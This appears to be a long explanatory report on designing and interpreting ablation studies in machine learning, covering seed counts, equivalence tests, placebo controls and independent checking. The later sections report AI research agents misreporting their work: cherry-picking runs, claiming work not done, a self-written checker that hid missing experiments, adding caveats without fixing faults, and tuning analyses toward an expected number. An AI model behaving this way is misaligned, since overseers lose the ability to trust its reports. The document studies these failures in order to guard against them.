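Suppose that scores in the two-component example vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.6. With n runs per arm (an arm is one version of the method), the difference between two averages has a standard error of

SE = 0.6 × √(2/n)

With three seeds per arm this is 0.49, and the 95% interval is 1.96 times as much on either side, or ±0.96. The measured drop of 0.9 could therefore reflect a true drop anywhere from −0.06 to 1.86, and the experimenter cannot tell it from zero. If the true drop is 0.9, an experiment of this size will miss it more than half the time. To detect it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs

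n = 2 × 0.6² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.9² ≈ 7

seeds per arm. This is a normal approximation, which treats the standard deviation as known. An experimenter who estimates it from the same six runs should use Student's t distribution, which widens the interval to about ±1.36. The requirement for 80% power then rises to eight or nine seeds. Interactions cost far more, because all four averages contribute noise. Detecting the interaction of 0.5 would take about 46 seeds in each of the four cells.

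Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If both arms use the same starting weights and data order, some of the random variation cancels out. A correlation of 0.5 between paired scores halves the variance of the difference compared with independent runs. But Krishnamachari warns that giving both arms the same seed is not enough. If one arm draws random weights, for instance, it uses extra random numbers, which can change every later draw, including the order of the data. The experimenter should generate the shared weights and data order once and use them in both arms.

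### Showing that a difference is small

A comparison of the weighting rule with random weights will probably show no significant difference, but this doesn't mean the two are equally good. With three seeds per arm, the interval around the measured difference of 0.1 runs from about −0.9 to 1.1. That includes zero, but it also includes 0.9, which would mean that discounting high-loss examples accounts for the whole 0.9 gain. More seeds may not produce a significant result either, since reliably detecting a true difference of 0.1 would take about 565 per arm.

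The null hypothesis in an equivalence test is that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, in either direction. The experimenter sets this margin before the runs, as the largest difference that would not matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), establishes equivalence at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

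Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of runs. When the true difference is zero and the target is an 80% chance of success, it becomes

n ≥ 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the margin. With σ = 0.6 and a margin of 0.5 points, the answer is 25 seeds per arm. If the measured difference is still 0.1, its 90% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.38. The experimenter can then say that discounting high-loss examples in particular is worth less than half a point. With three seeds the interval would be ±0.81, too wide to fit inside the margin whatever the result.

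Many published comparisons are in this position. Knopov and Shvai re-examined one of their own, in which two ways of training an image model differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equivalence margin was 0.01, and each method had two runs. Even if the methods were identical, the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing that they were equivalent within that margin. Twelve runs per method would give an 80% chance, though this estimate is rough because four runs are too few to estimate the spread well.

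They recommend at least five runs per method, with a pilot of four to six runs to estimate the spread. The pilot runs should stay out of the final test. Small pilots often underestimate the spread, which makes the main experiment too small. In simulations that drew on 1,000 trained image classifiers, experiments sized this way succeeded 60–66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Replacing the pilot's estimate with a cautious upper bound raised the success rate to 78–80% but required more runs.

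Whether two versions count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing text through a network made of many smaller ones. With a margin of 0.02 in the loss, five of ten pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did. The study also included a different kind of router whose loss was clearly lower, which shows that the experiment could detect a difference.

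A margin should reflect how large a difference would change the approver's decision. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), on making image models forget a category, set its margin in advance at 3–4 percentage points, about the spread between seeds. The researchers judged that any smaller difference wouldn't matter to an attacker. For the weighting rule, a margin of half a point would be too wide if the whole gain were 0.6 points.

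### Retuning and matching compute

Removing a component can make the remaining settings wrong. The proposer tuned the learning rate with the weights in place, and a slightly lower rate may be best without them. If the experimenter keeps the old rate, part of the drop in performance comes from the bad setting, and the component's effect looks too large.

Both versions therefore need a comparable tuning budget. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) makes this point about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. A new optimiser has an unfair advantage if it is carefully tuned while the standard one, AdamW, stays on default settings. Reusing AdamW's settings for the new optimiser can put it at a disadvantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimisers and found that fair tuning removed most of the speed advantages claimed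 over AdamW. For the best alternatives, the remaining speedup fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

Thorough tuning takes a lot of compute. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained 2,900 models and used about 30,000 GPU hours, even though its researchers tuned on shorter runs and reused the settings for longer ones. An experimenter with less compute can report the drop with all settings fixed and the drop after retuning only the settings that the component most plausibly affects. For the weighting rule, this is the learning rate. If a lower rate recovers the lost 0.9 points, the method doesn't need the weights. The final comparison should use fresh seeds, because the best of many tuning runs scores well partly by luck.

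The control should also match compute. The refinement steps in the example gained 3.1 points over the baseline, but they also gave the model more compute on each question. A fair control would use that compute in another way, perhaps by producing several independent answers and taking a vote. Experimenters can rarely match every resource at once. Two versions with the same number of parameters may need different amounts of compute, and two agents that make the same number of attempts may read prompts of very different lengths. The experimenter should match the resource that is the most plausible alternative explanation for the gain and report the others.

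### Placebos in code repair

Two preregistered studies from 2026 used these methods to test the common claim that an AI model repairs its code better when it sees what went wrong. Usually the model gets its failed program, the test results and an instruction to try again together, so a better score could come from any of these or from having another attempt.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated them. It used three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 model-task combinations in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each arm got four new attempts per combination and succeeded if a single program passed both the visible tests and further tests that never appeared in a prompt.

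| What the model saw besides the task | Successes out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |
| Its failed code, an instruction to correct it, and up to six test failures | 26 |
| Test failures only | 15 |
| Its failed code, the instruction, and generic advice as a placebo | 11 |
| Its failed code and the instruction | 8 |

The placebo arm used the same failed code, instruction, layout and number of bullet points as the arm with real test failures. Only the content of the bullets differed. İşcan compared the arms by counting the combinations that only one of them solved. The arm with real failures solved 22 of these and the placebo arm solved 7. If the content made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the real failures would occur about 0.4% of the time. So the information in the test results seemed to help a model that was looking at its failed code.

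But the model did just as well when it saw no feedback. If İşcan had compared only the arms that included failed code, he would have found a gain of 18 successes and a plausible reason for it. The fresh attempts suggest that the test results mostly made up for the harm done by showing the failed code. A follow-up arm that added the instruction to a fresh attempt had 23 successes, so the instruction alone probably did not cause the harm. The failed code also made the prompts about three times as long, and the experiment does not separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length.

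İşcan rightly does not treat the tie at 26 as proof that feedback and fresh attempts are equivalent. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to 4.4 percentage points, which is wide given that each arm succeeded only 9% of the time. The two arms also solved largely different tasks. The evidence that the content of the test results matters is fragile too. On 60 other combinations, the placebo did better, 3 to 1. In a later trial on 69 combinations where an earlier attempt had passed some of the tests, real test failures beat the placebo by one success.

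İşcan's second study, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), set a stricter rule in advance, crediting information about errors only if it beat both an untreated baseline and a placebo. On 40 difficult tasks, prompts with learned error patterns led to 10 successes and placebo prompts to 12. He also trained a small add-on to the model on 1,964 examples of failed code and its errors. The model solved 8 tasks both with and without the add-on, and 10 with a placebo add-on trained on the same errors assigned to the wrong tasks.

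These counts cover only the visible tests, and 40 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. For the prompts, İşcan required a lead over the placebo of at least five of the 40 tasks. The original placebo removed the task description along with the error information and named a nonexistent function, so almost any prompt about the real task would have beaten it. He noticed this in a pilot and restored the task description before the main comparison.

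## What ablations have found in practice, and how they mislead

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a well-documented case of a real gain with a doubtful explanation. Human researchers at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, released this small puzzle-solving network in June 2025. With 27 million parameters, it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation of coloured grids and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8%.

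*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) credits its results to a brain-inspired hierarchy of two modules. A fast module works out details, while a slow one plans, updating only after the fast one has taken several steps. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) noted that the paper has no ablation table, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the design help.

Several other parts could have produced the score. An outer loop feeds the network's output back into the network up to 16 times, and training corrects the answer after every pass. The researchers also turn each puzzle into as many as 1,000 altered copies, for instance by rotating or recolouring it, and take a majority vote over the answers. Finally, the network receives each new grid with an identifier for the puzzle instead of the puzzle's examples, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which identifier.

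### What ARC Prize found

The foundation that runs the benchmark tested both the gain and the explanation in August 2025. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks. A model that had overfitted to the public tasks might have dropped to 10% or less, so most of the gain was real. The analysts then changed parts of the system and compared scores on the public tasks:

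| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow two passes through the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | About twice the score |
| Train only on the 400 evaluation tasks, without the 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

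The 5-point gap probably overstates what the hierarchy adds, because the comparison favoured HRM in two ways. ARC Prize pointed out that HRM uses more compute than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of the difference. The analysts also hadn't tuned the transformer's settings. The two designs scored about the same with a single pass through the outer loop. HRM got worse when the analysts increased or decreased the number of fast and slow steps, which fits the original account. But this shows only that HRM works best with its original settings, since a transformer with no such steps came close.

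The outer loop mattered far more, mostly during training. When both networks answered in a single pass, the one trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than the one trained with a single pass.

The 31% result undermines a different assumption, that HRM learns general puzzle-solving skills from a broad set of tasks. In that run, the analysts trained the network only on the example pairs from the tasks they would score it on, keeping the answers to the test grids hidden. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns the particular tasks it will be tested on.

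### How later studies changed the picture

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight. The new version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and it ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes, so extra compute can't explain the new version's score.

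Jolicoeur-Martineau also built a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with one network and 7 million parameters. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.3% for HRM, and 87.4% on a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0%. It still has two internal states, one for the current answer and one for working. Merging them lowered the Sudoku score to 71.9%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggested that this was because a single state has to store the answer in the space it needs for reasoning.

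That ablation turned out to be misleading. In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, reported that a plain single-state network solved more than 99% of its training Sudokus but only 52.5–57.4% of new ones. A network that lacked space should have struggled with both, so overfitting is the more likely cause. They kept one state but turned each of its channels into a running average:

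s ← (1 − a)s + a·o

Here, s is the channel's value, o is the network's latest output for it, and a is a fixed rate, from 1 for the fastest channel to 1/49 for the slowest. The network reasons with all the channels, but the answer depends only on the slower half. The rates also varied at random during training. With the same data, parameters and compute, this design beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and matched it on mazes.

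So the second state is unnecessary, but removing it had also removed a slow path to the answer, which seems to matter. This partly supports the original explanation. HRM's designers credited processing at several speeds as well as a hierarchy of modules, and the different speeds may be what helps on Sudoku.

Whether separate modules help also depends on the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and shared modules with the same number of parameters. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, worse on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and about the same on arithmetic.

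ARC Prize's own explanation, that the loop lets the model refine its answer, is also in doubt. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM through individual Sudokus. The error usually stayed flat for many passes and then dropped to zero in one. The average over many puzzles falls smoothly only because the sudden drop comes at a different pass in each. Ren and Liu call this guessing. HRM could also change a correct answer to a wrong one. On puzzles with only one cell or one row missing, it kept the correct solution only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on the hard Sudokus from 55.0% to 59.9%. Also giving the model more guesses, by altering the inputs and using several saved versions of the network, raised accuracy to 96.9%.

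Once trained, TRM gains little on ARC-AGI-1 from passes after the first. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) measured 38.25% after the first pass and 40.50% after the fourth. *Less is More* and *Random Recursive Models* (2026) both point to deep supervision, which corrects the answer after every pass in training, as a main driver of performance. ARC Prize's ablation established that the loop matters, but showing how it helps requires separate tests.

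### Random rewards that worked

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematical ability. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely. The obvious explanation is that the model learns from the rewards which reasoning is right.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with what amounts to a placebo. They kept the training procedure and changed only the rewards. These were the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the benchmark MATH-500:

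| What the training rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Attempts chosen at random | 21.4 |

Random rewards kept about three quarters of the gain. They often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

The researchers suggested that training had strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's useful habit of reasoning by writing computer code, even when it can't run the code. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with uninformative rewards. They attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the model. Without clipping, random rewards should push the model in no particular direction on average, but clipping makes the updates favour whatever the model already tends to write.

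Other researchers disputed both the size of the effect and its cause. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argued that several papers, this one included, had underestimated how well the models did before training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. When they gave the model the first 60% of each question, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, argued that random rewards can help even when the model has not seen the benchmark. In their account, clipping matters because it makes the model's outputs less varied.

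The cause is still unsettled. An experimenter who ran the placebo only on Qwen would conclude that correct rewards hardly matter, while one who ran it only on Llama could conclude the opposite. A placebo result for one model family therefore needs repeating on another, and on a benchmark that the model can't have memorised.

### Batch normalisation

A method can work even if the explanation given for it is wrong. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a step that rescales the signals inside a network so that they have a standard mean and variance across each batch of training examples. With this step, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that the inputs to later layers keep shifting as earlier layers learn, and that normalisation helps by reducing this shift.

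Removing batch normalisation can't test whether it works by reducing shifts in the inputs to later layers, because any account of why it works predicts slower training without it. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by adding random noise after the normalisation step, with a mean and variance that changed at every training step. The inputs to later layers then shifted more than in a network without normalisation, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. The researchers proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so that larger weight updates are safe.

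Engineers were right to keep using batch normalisation, because the gain was real. The wrong explanation would have done more harm to someone who used it to design the next method and looked for better ways to stop internal covariate shift.

### A component that an AI system dropped

AI proposers have also run ablations on their own designs. In XCIENTIST's traffic forecaster, removing the filter that Wang and colleagues call a hard projection changed the average error by only 0.0019, less than 0.12%. XCIENTIST replaced the filter with a component that favours corrections containing information that Graph WaveNet missed. Removing this component raised the error by 0.0042 and made the forecasts less robust to missing data.

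Dropping the filter was reasonable, since it added complexity for little visible benefit, but the evidence for its replacement is not much stronger. An increase of 0.0042 is about 0.3% of the final error of 1.556, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much either figure varies between runs. If repeated runs differ by a few thousandths, the replacement may be no more useful than the filter, and neither may be useful at all.

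Another XCIENTIST design, a memory system for AI agents, did not have matched removals for every component. Its question-answering score rose from 0.306 to 0.391, and Wang and colleagues credit that gain only to the system as a whole.

### When other parts compensate

Researchers who switch off one part of a language model often find that other parts seem to take over some of that part's work, which makes it look less important than it was. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) proposes that the parts that seem to take over were already working against the missing part, and that removing it releases them.

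They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite truth value that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just switching these neurons off, the researchers set their activity to a series of values, which they expressed as doses:

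λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value they set, m is the neuron's average activity on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the partner minus its activity on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner. They then measured how much each later part of the model contributed to the correct verdict:

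E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the part contributes when the neuron carries no signal, and γ measures how strongly the part responds to the neuron, with a negative γ meaning that the part works against it. Of the 81 later parts examined, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Straight lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, which one would not expect of a backup that switches on only after a failure.

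Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to the model's preference for the right verdict, and another part subtracts 0.5 whenever the neuron is active. Switching the neuron off lowers the preference by 1.5. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, 1.5 measures the neuron's net effect on the whole model, not its own output of 2.0. Measuring the other parts before and after ablating the neuron, at several strengths, reveals the difference. Ahmad and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from one true-or-false task with a one-word answer, so other kinds of compensation may exist elsewhere.

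A model retrained without a component can compensate in a different way, by learning another way to reach the same result. Measuring the intermediate quantity, in this case how often the model repeats wrong labels, helps detect this. If a model trained without the weighting rule also stops repeating wrong labels, something else in its training prevents the memorising. The rule may still work as the proposer described, even though removing it does not worsen the result.

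### States the model never trained for

The dose formula also shows why switching a part off can do more than remove it. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives

λ = 2(2 − 0) / (−2) = −2

This goes past the value for a false statement and sends an exaggerated version of the wrong signal. If the two activities are 2.1 and 1.9, for example, the dose is −20. Replacing the neuron's activity with its average over many statements is better, but the dose can still be large when the two activities are close. The drop in performance then includes damage from a signal that never occurred in training.

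The result of an ablation can depend heavily on how a component is removed. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) disabled HRM's internal states while the model solved Sudokus. Disabling the slow module's state lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 points, and disabling the fast module's state at every pass did about as much harm. But freezing the fast state at an early value did almost no harm. Someone who only disabled the states would think the fast one was as important as the slow one.

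Rodrigues and Kang also show why the damage from an ablation should be compared with a control. They could read Sudoku constraints from HRM's slow state with about 90% accuracy, which suggested that the model uses this information to solve the puzzle. But removing the directions that carried the information had about the same effect as removing random directions.

A complete collapse in score can be equally misleading. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or incorrect puzzle identifier, its score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 40% to zero. The model needs the identifier because nothing else indicates which rule to apply, but that doesn't mean the identifier accounts for all 40 points.

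An experimenter can detect this kind of error by replacing the component in several ways, such as with zero, its average or a frozen value, and comparing each result with that of a random removal of the same size. If the conclusion depends on the replacement, retraining without the component is the safest course.

### Parts that cover for each other

Overlapping components can each look dispensable. For example, HRM uses altered copies of puzzles both as extra training data and to produce votes for the final answer. ARC Prize found that reducing the number of votes did less harm to networks trained on more copies. An experimenter who tested voting only on a network trained on many copies might therefore conclude that voting adds little. Roye-Azar and colleagues reported that removing the vote altogether from TRM lowered its score by 10.75 points.

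The neurons in the true-or-false experiment overlapped too. In models with two main neurons, weakening both a little affected the later parts more than the sum of the two separate effects, because each neuron could still carry the signal when the other was weak. Removing suspected duplicates both separately and together exposes this overlap. If the joint drop is much larger than the sum of the separate drops, neither part is as dispensable as it looked.

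### Removals that help

Removing a component sometimes raises the score. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (October 2026), Nguyen, Bair and Kolter looked for such cases among attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. In each of three models with about 3 billion parameters, they switched off every head in turn, kept the ten most promising, and tried every combination of up to three of them. They chose the best combination on one set of questions and measured its effect on another.

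Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some gains were small, such as the same model's rise from 50.4% to 52.0% on a set of programming problems. But if the removals had no effect, and each result were independent with even odds of a gain, all twelve would rise only about once in 4,000 tries.

One might conclude that these heads are defects. Nguyen and colleagues offer another possibility, in a simplified model that learns two tasks at once. One task needs a certain input feature with weight a, while the other should ignore it. If the network uses a single weight w for both, its total error from this feature is

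w² + (a − w)²

The best compromise is w = a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can concentrate this weight in one head. Removing that head sets w to zero, which eliminates the error on the task that should ignore the feature but raises the error on the other task from a²/4 to a², so the total doubles. The head looks harmful on one benchmark even though training had found the best solution for both tasks together.

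They don't claim that this explains the gains in the real language models, though it shows what an experimenter should check when removing a part raises the score. Testing on fresh questions can rule out a lucky choice among many heads, but only tests on other tasks can show whether the model needed the part for something else.

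## Who designs and runs the ablation

Whoever runs an ablation decides what to remove, what to put in its place, how many seeds to run and which results to report. If the proposer makes these decisions, it can support a wrong explanation with only accurate numbers. In the two-component example, it could remove the weights, measure the real drop of 0.9 points and report that the method needs them. Unless someone required the control, it could skip testing random weights, which would show that they keep 0.8 of those points.

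Choosing among seeds is even easier. Suppose the weights have no effect, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the proposer trains six models with the weights and six without. If it reports only the three best runs with the weights and the three worst without, removing the weights will appear, on average, to lower the score by about 0.8 points.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) points out that automated research systems include a step that selects which results go forward, and that they can try far more candidates than a person could before keeping the most favourable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines how research agents misreport their work and describes cases of selective reporting as well as invented results.

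Some proposers already plan ablations routinely. *NanoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research system with a stored rule to match every claimed component with a removal, replacement or simplification. The rule is sound, but the system applies it when a paper should be "reviewer-friendly", and the system still chooses which components to test and what replaces them. It also keeps the training schedule fixed, so its ablations would not show whether a lower learning rate recovers the lost performance.

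### What can be independent

Independence comes in layers, and an approver can have some without the others.

| What someone else controls | Bias that this removes |
|---|---|
| Design: the components, controls and margins | Testing only what suits the explanation |
| Code | Bugs and unmentioned settings in the proposer's program |
| Data | Examples on which the method happens to work |
| Seeds | Keeping lucky runs and dropping unlucky ones |
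| Scoring | A benchmark or metric that the proposer has optimised against |
| Interpretation | Reading a mixed result as support |

In Anthropic's August study, the scoring was independent of the agents, but the agents produced the methods and explanations. An AI model used as an outside experimenter is also less independent than it seems if it shares the proposer's errors.

### Three arrangements

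An approver who wants ten seeds each of the full method, the method without the weights, and the method with random weights needs 30 training runs.

Letting the proposer run the ablations and having someone else check them against the code and logs takes the fewest resources, because the check needs no further training runs. It can catch misreported numbers, but it can't reveal what a missing control would have shown, and it will miss discarded runs unless the proposer can't alter the logs.

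A separate team can instead use the proposer's code, choosing its own controls and seeds. It has to pay for the 30 runs and spend time getting someone else's program to work. The team should reproduce the original gain before removing anything. *AblateCell* (2026) builds this order into an agent for computational biology. Reproducing the gain can fail even when the team has the code. Ding and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate eighteen published studies centred on language models, which did not fully reproduce any of those whose code could run.

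An ablation that reuses the proposer's code also reuses its flaws. For example, if the proposer's program lowers the learning rate whenever the weights are on, turning off the weights will also restore the higher rate. The team will then blame the missing weights for a drop in performance that the higher learning rate caused.

Reimplementing the method from the written description avoids this, but the team has to write and tune a new program before it can start the 30 runs. If the gain disappears, the original code may have contained something that the description left out, or the team may have made a mistake. The proposer can always suggest the latter. As a compromise, the team can rewrite only the component that supposedly causes the gain and insert it into the proposer's program. This takes much less work and would still expose a hidden change to the learning rate, but flaws elsewhere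 in the program would remain.

### How well AI models plan ablations

If having people design these tests is too slow or expensive, an AI model other than the proposer could do it. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2026) measured how well models do this in two tasks.

The first task covers 83 papers with 230 ablations that human annotators extracted. A model reads each paper up to the end of the method section and proposes up to five ablations. Its score is the share of the paper's own ablations that it recovers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 53%. The second task uses 350 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose reviewers had asked for further ablations. A model reads the whole submission and names up to two missing ablations. Llama 3.1 405B did best, with 34%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 23%. No model averaged more than 38% across the two tasks.

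Ten doctoral students in machine learning also tried the first task, on one paper each. They recovered 77% of the ablations, and 62% of their proposals matched an ablation in the paper. On the same papers, Claude recovered 63% of the ablations, and 36% of its proposals matched. The students left out weak ideas, while the models tended to fill their quota of proposals.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better. Their mistakes are more informative than their scores. They were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a suitable replacement, and they often proposed varying a setting instead of isolating a core component. Their weakness at replacements matters because a matched control, which tests the mechanism, is a replacement.

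The first task is also an awkward measure of independent work, because it rewards a model for choosing the same ablations as the people who proposed the method. It counts a better control as a miss if they didn't think of it. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) addresses this by reserving the top mark for plans that are fairer or more rigorous than those in the original paper, though someone then has to judge which plans meet that standard.

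Automated judges have struggled with that. In *ABGEN* (2025), Zhao, Chen and colleagues gave models a summary of a language-processing study and the name of one component, and asked for an ablation of it. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, for consistency with the original study and for soundness. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated them on the same criteria. These are the averages:

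| Who designed the ablation | Rating by experts | Rating by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.80 | 4.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, the best model | 4.11 | 4.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, the lowest-rated model | 3.28 | 4.39 |

The automated judge rated the best model's designs as highly as the human experts' designs and found little wrong with the worst model's. The samples differ in size, and the human designs cover only 20 examples, but that is unlikely to explain why a gap of 1.5 points shrank to 0.3. The experts' biggest complaint about the best model was inconsistency with the original study, a criterion on which it scored 4.00, compared with 4.93 for people. An ablation with that fault may change more than the component it is supposed to test.

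### Finding the ablation that nobody reported

An independent checker also has to notice what is absent. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, included a task in which an agent audits a paper shortly before submission. The paper's method has three components, which allows eight configurations, but the 150 experiment logs cover only six, with 25 seeds each. The draft reports these accuracies:

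| | A off | A on |
|---|---|---|
| **B off, C off** | 0.601 | 0.780 |
| **B off, C on** | 0.679 | 0.856 |
| **B on, C off** | missing | 0.902 |
| **B on, C on** | missing | 0.981 |

The draft calls A the main driver and says that removing it hurts in every configuration. The logs support this only when B is off, where A adds about 0.18. B adds about 0.12 when A is on, but this doesn't show that B contributes less. If the missing accuracies were 0.88 and 0.96, B would add 0.28 on its own, and A would add only 0.02 once B was present. Running 25 seeds per configuration makes the reported figures precise, but it can't show which component matters more.

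The published scores are for groups of tasks, and the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, solved 64.7% of the group that includes this task. The instructions told the agent that configurations might be missing and asked it to list them. A checker who receives only the finished table has to think of looking for missing configurations without being told.

### Agents that check their own work

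AI agents often accept results too easily when they check their own experiments. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, mostly from US national laboratories. The original scientists chose the directions and set the conditions for success. The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-verification in 58. In those runs, the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

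In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings. The program that launched the experiments included these families at only one setting, so four planned experiments never ran. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launcher, not from the plan. The checker reported 41 out of 41 complete, and the agent kept trusting that figure in later reviews. If the missing experiments had been ablations, the agent could have written in good faith in its final report that the set was complete. A checker that used a plan frozen before the runs would have found the gap.

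Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. The newest models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed every check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents had no paper that passed every check. But GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge, so a different judge needs to confirm its result.

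An agent may not repair a fault even after a reviewer finds it. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents submitted drafts for AI review dozens of times, and none was accepted. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. An agent could likewise admit that a control is missing and still not run it, so whoever checks the ablations needs the power to order new ones.

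### Rerunning someone else's work

Rerunning the original experiment and planning a new one are separate skills. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested the first in a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science study, using the original data and code, and to look for coding errors.

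Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT do the work with little human oversight reproduced 37%. The human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted ones. The trial took place between February and November 2024, and ChatGPT was a chatbot that people had to steer, so the 37% result is weak evidence of what a current coding agent can do. Brodeur and colleagues describe that figure as a likely lower bound.

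Later agents can run the code themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex and found that extra context about a study helps them work through a complicated set of files but makes them less independent as validators. An agent that knows the expected number can keep adjusting the analysis until it gets that number. To guard against this in an ablation, the outside team could receive the code and a description of the method but not the proposer's results until it has recorded its own.

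### When nobody can repeat the full run

These arrangements all work only if someone can afford to retrain the model. That is rarely true for the largest models, so the ablations have to use smaller ones.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so training a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the data takes about 1% as much compute. At that scale, the 30 runs in the earlier plan would together use about 30% of the compute of one full run.

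Small runs can show whether the gain at that size depends on the property the proposer names, and they can expose a mistake in the code with little compute. But they can't show that the gain survives in the large model, or that it has the same cause there. The speed advantages in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* were real at smaller sizes but shrank as models grew.

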